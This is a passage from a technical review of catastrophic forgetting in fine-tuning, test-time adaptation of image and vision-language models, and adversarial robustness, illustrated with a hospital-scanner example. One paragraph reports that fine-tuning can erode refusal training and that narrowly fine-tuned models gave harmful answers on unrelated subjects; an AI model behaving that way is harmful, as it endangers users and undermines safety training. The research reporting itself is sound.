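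*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) adds related evidence by testing whether a small disturbance during fine-tuning led to a different final model. Longer pretraining made small vision models more stable by this measure, but it did not consistently make language models more stable and sometimes made them less so.

### The learning rate as an alternative explanation

Studies from 2026 reproduced the effect but attributed much of it to the learning rate. Their explanation involves sharpness, a measure of how steeply a model's error curves upwards as its weights change.

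A model with a single weight w shows how the learning rate limits sharpness. Suppose the model's error is ½hw², where h is the sharpness. A training step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If ηh is greater than 2, every step moves w further from the minimum, so training cannot settle anywhere with a sharpness above 2/η. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this limit from 20 to 200, so training can settle in much sharper regions.

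Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, estimated sharpness in five language models by adding noise to their weights and measuring how much their predictions changed. The developers of two of them, SmolLM 3B and Apertus 8B, had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Sharpness in these two models stayed steady while the rate was constant and rose steeply once it fell. From then on, SmolLM also forgot much more in fine-tuning, which the number of tokens alone would not explain.

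Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The final learning rate also does not easily explain the results from Springer and colleagues' small models, because it was zero for all of them and those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. However, longer runs take more steps at low learning rates, so the two explanations are still hard to separate.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the effect of the learning rate directly by pretraining models without lowering it. Before fine-tuning, their models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights scored 1.7 and 0.8 points below the best conventionally trained model of the same size. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above. A lead of 0.3 points is small, but when the team added another training stage before fine-tuning,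 as many developers now do, the leads were 0.8 and 1.1 points. Choosing the base model with the best scores may therefore lead to a worse model after fine-tuning.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a team that includes three of the researchers behind the original overtraining study, give an approximation for small updates:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × sharpness in that direction

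One study pretrained language models with a method that minimises the error at the worst nearby setting of the weights, instead of at the current one. When a model with 60 million weights then learned computer code, the method reduced forgetting, measured as the rise in error on pretraining text, from 0.5 to 0.1 for the same performance on code. The advantage remained between base models of equal quality, so the method was not just slowing down pretraining. The study also applied it to OLMo-2-1B for 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. Fine-tuning on mathematics then caused 31% less forgetting than after the standard recipe.

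The learning rate in fine-tuning also affects how much general ability a model keeps. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each, and compared versions that fitted the new data equally well. Versions trained with larger steps (higher learning rates) had lost more of their general ability. A step twice as long moves the model's features about twice as far but reduces the error by less than twice as much, so large steps change the features more for the same amount of learning. This fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that their most fragile image model lost far less accuracy after they changed the optimiser and learning rate. But Rofin and colleagues measured success only on the training data, so developers cannot use their results to work out how small the steps can be before the model handles new cases less well.

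### KL divergence on the new task

Sharpness is a property of the initial model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a property of the update that would predict forgetting, and found one in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two models that give answer y with probabilities p(y) and q(y), it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

where the sum covers all possible answers. Suppose the initial model calls a particular tumour benign half the time and malignant half the time, while the adapted model calls it benign 90% of the time. The divergence from initial to adapted model is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the adapted model says "benign" 99% of the time, the divergence is 1.61. It is zero only when the two models give every answer equally often. The order of the models matters, because swapping them in the first case gives 0.37.

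Shenfeld and colleagues compared two ways of adapting a model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate answers written by someone else. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. This is called on-policy training because the examples come from the current model. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. With reinforcement learning, the models improved at the new task and kept nearly all of their earlier abilities. Supervised fine-tuning produced similar gains but also large losses, especially in mathematics.

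To find out why, the team built a much smaller problem. A network first learned to recognise digits and items of clothing, then learned to label even digits with any even digit and odd digits with any odd digit. Many sets of labels are correct under this rule, and the researchers could check which of them made the network forget the clothing. They fitted a curve for each possible predictor and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explained. R² was 0.96 for KL divergence measured only on the digits, between 0.34 and 0.58 for changes in the weights, and about 0.5 for changes in the network's internal features. In the language models, R² for KL divergence was 0.71.

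The sharpness account does not easily explain the low scores for weight changes. One of these measures counted changes more heavily if they mattered for the earlier task, which makes it close to the approximation from Watts and colleagues, yet it scored only 0.58. Their formula holds only for small updates, so the weights may have changed too much for it to apply.

The choice of algorithm did not matter in itself. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which fully correct set of labels had the lowest KL divergence from the initial network. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

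### Why a model's own answers keep it closer

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in full sentences 60% of the time, correctly in one word 10% of the time, and wrongly 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning can reach full accuracy by removing the wrong answers and keeping full-sentence and one-word answers in the same proportion, at about 86% and 14%. The KL divergence from the adapted model to the initial model is then ln(1/0.7), or 0.36. If developers instead supply demonstrations that all give correct one-word answers, the fully trained model always answers that way. It is just as accurate, but the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

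Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all fully accurate solutions, the one that keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as the initial model diverges least from it. Their proof uses a divergence that takes the two models in the opposite order from the one that best predicted forgetting. The difference probably matters little, since both orders predicted forgetting well in the small problem (R² of 0.93 and 0.96).

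*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a simple theoretical model. Supervised fine-tuning can cause forgetting even if every demonstration is correct, because the fine-tuned model also learns their style, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a larger comparison with two families of language models. They trained each model on one task and tested it on several others. The table shows the larger models' gains on the new task and their average losses on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement. For supervised fine-tuning, a much larger model wrote the answers, and the team kept only the correct ones.

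| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
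| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on KL divergence, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm learned less but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues conclude, like Shenfeld and colleagues, that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting mainly because it trains on the model's current answers. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers collected once from the initial model still caused forgetting. When the team collected new ones before each pass through the data, it caused little or none and took less computation than full reinforcement learning.

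A familiar argument about KL divergence predicts the opposite result, that reinforcement learning should be the method that abandons old abilities. The argument compares the model with a target distribution that contains both the old abilities and the new one. Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL, KL(target‖model), which is large when the model rarely gives an answer that is common in the target, so the model should spread out to cover the whole target. Reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, KL(model‖target), which can be small even if the model covers only part of the target.

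Chen and colleagues used bell curves to show where the argument fails. Their target had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, the argument held. After learning the new task, the model had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had two curves, it lost 0.12 under forward KL and almost nothing under reverse KL, because it could move one curve to the new task and leave the other where it was. The second case is probably more realistic, since language models can already do many different things. But reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new task was far enough from anything the model already did.

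Forward KL does badly here partly because all the training examples come from the new task. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves in a similar model that supervised fine-tuning on new data alone eventually reduces the share of old behaviour to zero. If 20% of the examples come from the old task, the best-fitting model keeps a 20% share.

### How far the KL result generalises

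Later tests found a weaker relation between KL divergence and forgetting. Across the models, methods and tasks that Chen and colleagues checked, the correlation was 0.52, so divergence explained about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In some pairs of results, higher divergence came with less forgetting. A small Qwen model lost 14 points on other tasks after supervised fine-tuning on general knowledge, with a divergence of 3.0. After reinforcement learning on arithmetic, the same model had a divergence of 34.9 and lost less than one point. The level of divergence that is safe may therefore depend on the task.

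*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relation on models that were learning new facts. The correlation was moderate and positive on one dataset, but often negative on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation is based on only six results, so this is weak evidence against the rule, but it comes from the kind of specialist domain where developers would want to use the rule.

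Shenfeld and colleagues say nobody yet knows why a larger divergence on the new task would damage old abilities, or whether the relation holds in the largest models. Nearly all the experiments described here used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, which are small by 2026 standards.

### Specialist models and their general-purpose bases

Forgetting might be acceptable if specialist training reliably improved a model in its own field. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, comparing seven medical language models with the general models they were adapted from. Results on medical questions can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, so a prompt chosen to suit the medical model puts the general model at a disadvantage. The team therefore chose the best prompt for each model separately.

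When the prompts included three worked examples, the medical models did better than their base models in about 12% of comparisons and worse in about 38%. In the other half, the difference was not statistically significant. This may be because the base models had already trained on similar text, as Sagawa and colleagues suggested for online comments and reviews. These results concern question answering, and specialist training may still help with a hospital's own notes. But a developer should not assume that a medical model is better at medicine than its base.

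Fine-tuning can weaken the training that teaches language models to refuse harmful requests. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests because earlier researchers had found that this often happens even when nobody intends it. They report only average losses across all the other tasks, so their results don't show how much of the damage concerned safety. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that some models fine-tuned on one narrow programming task gave harmful answers to questions on unrelated subjects. Tests of accuracy in the new domain would not reveal such a change.

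### What developers can measure before and after adaptation

Before adapting a model, developers can record its results on the abilities they want to keep and test its sensitivity by adding noise to its weights. The noise test needs only the weights and some ordinary text, so it can help them choose between two base models. It cannot predict how many points the chosen model will lose, because random noise moves the weights in all directions, while fine-tuning moves them in one particular direction that developers don't know until they have trained the model.

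KL divergence can be measured once training starts and requires no data from earlier tasks, so developers can monitor it throughout and penalise it if it grows. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined a small penalty of this kind with data that approximate the model's earlier training data. Across four models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, the combination reduced forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the models learned the new task as well as with standard fine-tuning. A penalty ten times larger nearly eliminated forgetting but made the models slightly worse at the new task.

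The loss of an ability can be measured only after adaptation, and only if someone tests for it. Chen and colleagues compared the Llama 8B model's answers in ordinary conversation with GPT-4's. Llama won 41.6% of the comparisons before supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic puzzles and none afterwards, although its arithmetic had improved by 25 points. A hospital that adapts a language model to its own records would need to repeat its earlier tests on the adapted model, including those for safety and for work in other departments.

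## Experiments on models that adapt while in use

Testing a model before use is not enough with test-time adaptation, because the model changes with every batch it receives. Developers can test the initial model and its update rule, but they can't know in advance how the model will behave after a thousand updates. Many methods looked good in early studies, which measured accuracy over short periods, but in longer tests some of them became less accurate than a model that never adapted.

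### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which put each feature on a common scale:

output = γ × (feature − mean) / standard deviation + β

During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch, and the network learns the scale γ and the shift β. After training, it normally uses a mean and standard deviation stored from the training data. Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, but a new scanner produces fainter images, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. A value of 7 is high for the new scanner, but normalizing it with the stored statistics gives −1.5, so later layers treat it as unusually low. Normalizing with statistics from the new images gives +1.

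Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the stored statistics in this way and left every learned weight alone. They used ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet test images with 15 kinds of simulated corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five levels of severity. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. For small batches, which give noisy estimates, they blended the two sources:

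mean = (N × training mean + n × batch mean) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of images in the batch, and N sets how much weight the training data get. With N = 16 and eight images, the batch gets a weight of one third. After the team tuned N on other corruptions, batches of eight achieved most of the possible gain, reaching 48.6% accuracy.

Correcting means and variances helps only if those are what the shift changed. The method gave no improvement on ImageNetV2, whose new photographs are an example of natural change. The error rate stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that standard networks get wrong. But accuracy on the paintings and sculptures of ImageNet-R rose from 36.2% to 40.1%.

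The effect of re-estimation also depended on the initial model. Schneider and colleagues measured corruption error on a scale where AlexNet, an older network, scores 100. Re-estimation cut the error of a large network trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. When the same network had been pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, re-estimation barely changed the error (51.7 to 51.6), and it raised the error of a bigger pretrained version from 45.7 to 47.3. Pretraining on so many images had apparently made much of this correction unnecessary.

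### Minimising entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a learning step. Their method also takes the mean and standard deviation from each test batch, then adjusts γ and β to make the model's predictions more confident. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. The loss is the entropy of the predictions,

H = −Σ p log p

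where p is the probability of each class and the sum covers all classes. Entropy is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when it gives every class the same probability.

Suppose the model gives a tumour a 0.6 probability of being benign and 0.4 of being malignant. The entropy is 0.67 (with natural logarithms). It would be 0.33 if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, so training, which lowers entropy, pushes the prediction in that direction. If the update acts directly on the log-odds, one gradient step of size 1 raises the probability of "benign" from 0.60 to 0.62. This improves the prediction if the tumour is benign, but if it is malignant, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.40 to 0.38. The update is the same in both cases because the loss does not include the true label.

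Tent can work because confident predictions are right more often than uncertain ones, as Wang and colleagues confirmed on corrupted images. All images in a batch share the same scales and shifts, so an adjustment that suits the confident cases may also correct some uncertain ones. On ImageNet-C, Tent reached 56.0% accuracy, compared with 50.1% from re-estimating the normalization statistics alone. It also raised the accuracy of a network trained on photographed house numbers from 81.8% to 90.0% on handwritten digits.

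In the opposite direction, from handwritten digits to house numbers, accuracy fell from 28.7% to 20.2%. As in self-training, a model that is wrong about most inputs reinforces its own errors. Tent also did not help on ImageNetV2. It would not help with the brightness rule in the two-hospital example either, because a model using that rule could be confidently wrong about every scan at the new hospital, which would leave almost no entropy to reduce.

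### How a model collapses

A model that calls every scan benign with certainty is useless, but it minimizes the loss because its predictions have zero entropy. To see how training can produce such a model, suppose the only adjustable parameter is a single number added to the benign log-odds of every scan.

1. A batch contains five benign and five malignant tumours. The model gets one malignant tumour wrong, so it gives six scans a 0.6 probability of being benign and four a 0.6 probability of being malignant.
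2. Each prediction pulls the shift in its own direction with equal force. Five against five would have cancelled out, but with six against four the shift moves towards "benign".
3. The six benign predictions, including the wrong one, become more confident, and the four malignant ones become less so. Predictions near 0.5 exert less pull, so the imbalance grows.
4. If later batches look the same, the four eventually reach 0.5, when the six stand at 0.69. One more step makes all ten benign.
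5. Every prediction now pulls the same way, and the model's certainty keeps growing.

A real network adjusts thousands of scales and shifts for many classes, so collapse usually takes longer and leaves the network predicting a few classes instead of one. Collapse can also be hard to predict. Entropy minimisation makes the adjusted weights grow steadily. This growth might have served as a warning, but Press, Schneider and colleagues found that the weights became extremely large only after accuracy had collapsed.

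One defence is to select which images the model learns from. According to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), EATA's developers found that adapting on high-entropy images, where the model's predictions are uncertain, can hurt performance, so their method skips them. This does not remove confident errors, which become more frequent as a model approaches collapse.

### What the batches must contain

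Both mechanisms treat a batch as a sample of the new domain. This works well when the corruption is steady, the classes are mixed and the batch is large. In a control experiment, Schneider and colleagues shuffled ImageNet-C so that each batch contained many kinds of corruption. Re-estimating the mean and standard deviation then raised accuracy only from 38.9% to 39.1%, because no single pair of values suited all the images.

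When one class dominates a batch, normalisation causes a different problem by removing much of the evidence for that class. If a clinic schedules its referred patients together, for example, a batch may contain almost only malignant tumours. Features that indicate malignancy will then have a high mean, which normalisation subtracts. Entropy minimisation makes this worse by rewarding agreement with the majority.

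*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) tested Tent on ImageNet-R separately with a class-imbalanced stream and with images that arrived one at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Group and layer normalisation compute their statistics within a single image, so the other images in the batch don't affect those statistics.

| Network | Unadapted | Tent, imbalanced classes | Tent, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
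| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 36.2 | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 40.8 | 41.7 | 42.2 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 43.1 | 45.2 | 40.5 |

In both conditions, Tent ruined the network that used batch normalisation. The other two networks were much more stable, although the transformer still lost 2.6 points when images arrived one at a time. The choice of normalisation layer, which developers make long before they consider adaptation, therefore affected these results far more than Tent did. A hospital could also mix cases from several days before updating the model, but this cannot help if nearly all of its patients belong to one class.

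### A longer test and a simple reset

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) suspected that existing tests were too short to show whether adaptation remains stable. The usual test ran a model through the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C one after another, 750,000 images in all. Some corruptions were much harder than others, so it was difficult to tell whether a model was getting worse or had just reached harder images.

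Their benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), uses 7.5 million images per run. Each image has two corruptions. One fades in small steps as the other strengthens, and then a third replaces the first. The researchers measured an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy on each combination and chose a path that kept it nearly constant, at about 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard), so a fall in an adapting model's accuracy is unlikely to come from harder images. Each difficulty level has nine runs, which combine three speeds of change with three orders of corruption.

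They compared existing methods with their own, RDumb, which adapts for 1,000 batches of 64 images and then restores the initial weights. Between resets it uses ETA, a form of entropy minimisation that skips uncertain images and images whose predictions resemble the recent average. EATA is ETA with a penalty for moving away from the initial weights. CoTTA learns from averaged predictions on altered copies of each image and restores a random 0.1% of the weights at every step. The table shows the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 in per cent.

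| Method | Older, shorter test | CCC Easy | CCC Medium | CCC Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Re-estimated statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA did better than every other existing method on the shorter test, but its accuracy on CCC Medium was about 1%. Of the seven recent methods tested, only EATA stayed above the unadapted ResNet-50, and it too fell below the baseline on CCC Medium with a vision transformer (38.5% against 42.0%). RDumb reached 50.2% in that same setting. Re-estimating statistics without any learning never fell below the baseline in these tests, probably because each batch starts afresh and errors cannot accumulate.

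Resetting works because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. On corruptions held out for tuning, it reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images and then declined more slowly than it had improved. The model therefore spends little time relearning after each reset. The reset interval made little difference, with accuracy at 46.0% for resets every 500 batches, 46.7% for every 1,000 and 46.4% for every 2,000.

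These numbers are large for a hospital. A department that reads 200 scans a day would take about two months to collect 12,500 images and more than ten months to reach its first reset. A task with two classes may need fewer images than one with 1,000 classes, but the scanner could easily have changed again in the meantime.

Restoring the initial model does not guarantee that adaptation helps between resets. On CCC Hard, a Swin transformer scored 9.3% unadapted and 8.0% with RDumb. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticizes resetting because accuracy drops sharply after each reset and one fixed interval is unlikely to suit every situation. It notes that Press and colleagues tested only simulated corruptions, and reports that the same long-term problem also occurs without them, on ImageNet-R and DomainNet.

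### Resetting when predictions become concentrated

A better reset would happen when the model is close to collapse and would keep whatever useful things it had learned. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) proposed SAR, which resets the model when its predictions become extremely confident. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, March 2026) proposed a trigger based on how many classes the model still predicts.

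For each batch, the method averages the model's raw scores over all images, converts the averages into class probabilities p, and calculates the concentration

C = Σ p ln p

C is entropy with the opposite sign. With four classes, C is −1.39 if all four are equally likely. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, C is −0.17. The method keeps a running average of C and triggers a reset as soon as a batch's C exceeds that average. After a reset, the running average restarts at a high value, which gives the model time to adapt before another reset.

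The size of the excess determines how much of the network to reset. A slight excess resets only the layers nearest the output, where earlier research found that damage from wrong labels begins. A larger one extends the reset towards the input. In a network with 15 layers, for example, a calculated share of 50% returns the last eight to their initial values. A separate penalty then pulls weights that were important for earlier domains back towards their averages over time.

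Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between concentration and accuracy for ETA on CCC Hard. By their definition, high concentration should accompany low accuracy, so the correlation should be negative, and 0.88 is presumably its absolute value. This result, from one method on one very hard benchmark, supports using the trigger as a warning there, but doesn't show how often the trigger would give a false alarm in a clinic.

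Lim and colleagues' headline result is a 44.12% relative improvement in accuracy on CCC Hard. Accuracy rose from 15.41% to 22.21%, or 6.8 percentage points, when another method, ROID, was combined with adaptive resets instead of periodic ones. The gain is substantial, but the adapted model still misclassified nearly four in five images. With adaptive resets instead of none, ROID's accuracy rose from 49.9% to 51.4% on CCC Easy and from 46.2% to 46.5% on ImageNet-D109, whose domains are not simulated corruptions. Lim and colleagues also chose their settings on a small held-out part of CCC Hard, the benchmark with the largest gain.

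Both parts of the reset contributed to accuracy. In a separate comparison on CCC Hard, the full method scored 21.4%. Replacing the trigger with a fixed interval lowered the score to 17.2%, and resetting every layer each time lowered it to 16.0%. The trigger was more useful when corruptions lasted for irregular periods. On one such version of CCC Hard, periodic resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while adaptive resets raised it to 21.6%.

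A batch can also be concentrated because the patients really do have the same condition. If this persists, the running average rises and the resets should stop. Lim and colleagues argue that a reset is still desirable for short runs of similar patients, because such batches give biased updates. In one test, accuracy improved when they lowered the threshold to allow more unnecessary resets. The trigger is therefore reasonable for deciding when to restore weights, but less suitable for telling staff that something has changed because, unlike statistical monitors, it puts no limit on false alarms.

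### Vision-language models

Most of these experiments used networks trained on ImageNet. Researchers have since turned to vision-language models such as CLIP. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that papers on adapting these models often copied baseline results from one another despite differences in prompts and model versions. They reran 15 adaptation methods under the same conditions on 15 datasets. Ten of these are specialised collections, including aircraft, flowers and satellite images, and five are ImageNet and its variants.

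Eight methods adapt to each image separately, so errors don't carry over to the next. TPT, from 2022, makes 63 altered copies of an image, keeps the versions on which CLIP is most confident, and adjusts the text prompt to lower the entropy of CLIP's average prediction across them. Seven other methods process a stream of images and use information from earlier ones, which several of them store in a memory.

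The table shows selected results for a CLIP model based on ResNet-50. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. BoostAdapter and ECALP use earlier images. C-TPT is a version of TPT designed to protect calibration.

| Method | Accuracy, specialised datasets (%) | Accuracy, ImageNet and variants (%) | Calibration error, specialised datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
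| Unadapted CLIP | 55.8 | 44.2 | 5.7 |
| TPT | 57.8 | 47.2 | 11.3 |
| C-TPT | 57.4 | 46.2 | 6.6 |
| BoostAdapter | 58.6 | 48.1 | 17.3 |
| ECALP | 59.4 | 46.1 | 32.2 |

TPT beat the unadapted model by two to three points. Three years of work then brought only small gains over TPT. No later method beat it by more than 1.6 points on the specialised datasets or 0.9 on ImageNet and its variants, and no other single-image method beat it at all on the specialised datasets.

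Calibration got worse under every method for which Sheng and colleagues measured it. ECALP had the highest accuracy on the specialised datasets but also the largest calibration error. Overconfidence is the risk a hospital would take with a loss that rewards confidence, but ECALP does not minimise entropy, so its overconfidence had another cause. Adaptation also made unfamiliar inputs harder to recognise. When the researchers removed half of the classes and used confidence to identify images from them, the AUC fell from 66.2% to between 62.1% and 65.6% for the single-image methods. Both changes weaken a model's ability to detect that it is performing badly, the second goal in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

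The benefit depended on the initial model. For SigLIP, a stronger model of the same kind as CLIP, the best single-image method raised average accuracy on ImageNet and its variants from 69.0% to 73.5%. On the specialised datasets, only TPT improved on unadapted SigLIP, by 0.2 points. The single-image methods also helped less after fine-tuning. TPT raised CLIP's accuracy on the specialised datasets by 2.0 points, but by only 0.9 points once CLIP's text prompt had been tuned on labelled ImageNet pictures. When CLIP was first fine-tuned with a method that adjusts both the text and the image side, four of the single-image methods lowered accuracy.

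### Deadlines and computing budgets

Accuracy is usually measured as if the next batch arrives only after the model has finished adapting, but a camera on a production line keeps producing images in the meantime. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) measured how adaptation performs under three kinds of time limit. In the first, batches arrive at fixed intervals and the system loses any that it cannot process in time. In the second, every batch gets a prediction, but late predictions count for less. The third limits the total time spent on adaptation, after which the model stops updating.

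The main experiment compared nine methods under 16 versions of these limits on each of the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, making 240 comparisons. Tests with other networks, datasets and hardware brought the total to more than 750. Without a time limit, a method called CMF was the most accurate on 10 of the 15 corruptions. With time limits, it came first in only 29 of the 240 comparisons and did worse than the unadapted model in 79. Another method, ETA, came first in 103 of the 240, though it never came first without a time limit.

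The table shows why for the strictest version of the first limit, where batches arrive about as fast as an unadapted ResNet-50 can process them. The final score counts images in lost batches as errors.

| Method | Time per batch (ms) | Accuracy without a limit (%) | Batches processed (%) | Score with the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 38.7 | 18.2 | 100 | 18.2 |
| Re-estimated statistics only | 41.1 | 31.7 | 97.2 | 30.8 |
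| Tent | 97.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 16.6 |
| ETA | 97.7 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 18.7 |
| CMF | 160.1 | 49.1 | 25.1 | 11.5 |

Learning from a batch takes longer than classifying it, so CMF missed three batches in four. Even perfect accuracy on the rest would have given it a score of only 25.1%, lower than that of re-estimated statistics. When batches arrived at a quarter of the speed, the methods ranked almost the same as they did without a time limit (a rank correlation of 0.97, against −0.19 at full speed). The ordinary ranking is therefore reliable for a hospital that reads scans hours after taking them, but not for one that analyses live video. The timings come from a single graphics card and each method's default settings, so the speed at which the ranking changes will differ with other hardware or settings.

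Some methods also failed when their computing time was limited. With one second allowed for adaptation on each corruption, most of the learning methods had to stop adapting within about 20 batches. Tent, ETA and CMF then scored 0.1% on the remaining images, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. They had discarded the stored training statistics, and the replacements they had accumulated were not yet usable. SHOT-IM, which kept the training statistics, stayed at 32.2%. A hospital that wants to stop adapting its model should therefore restore a saved copy of the initial model, because the current one may no longer work if frozen.

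## Adversarial tests of adapted models

A new scanner changes images in the same way whatever model processes them, but an attacker looks for the change that makes a particular model fail. A model can therefore do well on average in a new domain and still have no defence against deliberate changes. Adaptation raises two separate security questions: whether an adapted model resists altered inputs, and whether outsiders can influence the adaptation itself.

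### Bounded perturbations and robust accuracy

Suppose a model scores a scan by adding up 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by 1 or −1. Noise that moves every value up or down at random by 1/255 mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the score by about 1.5. An attacker who moves every value by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the score, shifts it by about 588. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why a model can tolerate noise and still fail under an attack that changes each pixel no more than the noise did.

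Researchers usually limit the attacker to a bounded perturbation, meaning a change δ that moves no pixel value by more than a budget ε. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common budget is 2/255, which is hard to see. Robust accuracy is the share of cases for which the model f gives the right label y under every allowed change:

f(x + δ) = y for all δ with |δⱼ| ≤ ε at every pixel value j

Making no change is also allowed, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images.

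Researchers can't test every possible change to an input, so they run an attack that searches for changes that cause errors. They then measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) tested a model adapted from computer renderings to photographs. Its robust accuracy was 41% under a one-step attack, 4% with 20 steps and 3% with 100.

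### Adaptation without a defence

*Robustified Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Chao and Yan, 2020) is one of the first studies of attacks on unsupervised adaptation. It uses two adaptation methods, ADDA and SRDC, and compares several ways of adding adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images with their correct labels. The table shows the results in per cent, averaged over the six source-target pairs of Office-31. The attack budget is about 8/255.

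| Training | ADDA: clean | ADDA: robust | SRDC: clean | SRDC: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation only | 82.3 | 0.1 | 88.9 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training on the source | 78.3 | 19.8 | 85.0 | 57.3 |
| The same, plus training without labels on the target | 57.1 | 46.8 | 66.7 | 52.2 |
| CURDA, their own method | 81.2 | 77.9 | 87.1 | 83.8 |

Without adversarial training, the adapted models had almost no defence against adversarial attacks. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that robustness learned on the source domain is hard to transfer to the target domain. Their conclusion fits the results for ADDA, but SRDC preserved much more of the robustness, so the loss depends heavily on the adaptation method.

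Some of what looks like lost robustness is ordinary error on the target. In *DART*, Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024) trained models on attacked source images and tested them on the target, in both directions between computer renderings and photographs. Averaged over the two directions, accuracy was 36.2% on clean target images and 28.5% under attack. About 79% of the correct answers therefore stayed correct under attack, and the low robust accuracy came mainly from errors the models already made on clean images.

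### Why missing target labels matter

Adversarial training finds the change to an image that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to give the changed image the correct label. Both steps normally use the label, which developers don't have for target images.

One substitute is to require the same prediction for an image and its attacked copy. But if a model classifies a malignant tumour as benign, this trains it to make the same error under attack. It can also create new errors, because when an attack moves the copy into the wrong class, the model can make the predictions match by moving the original there too. In the table, this kind of training on the target cut ADDA's clean accuracy by 21 points and SRDC's by 18, and it also reduced SRDC's robust accuracy.

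CURDA is designed to prevent this by using source images as fixed reference points. It assigns pseudo-labels to target images the model classifies confidently, then pulls the features of each image and its attacked copy towards those of source images of the same class. The results are good, but they cover only one type of attack, and stronger attacks might cause more failures.

### Starting from a robust initial model

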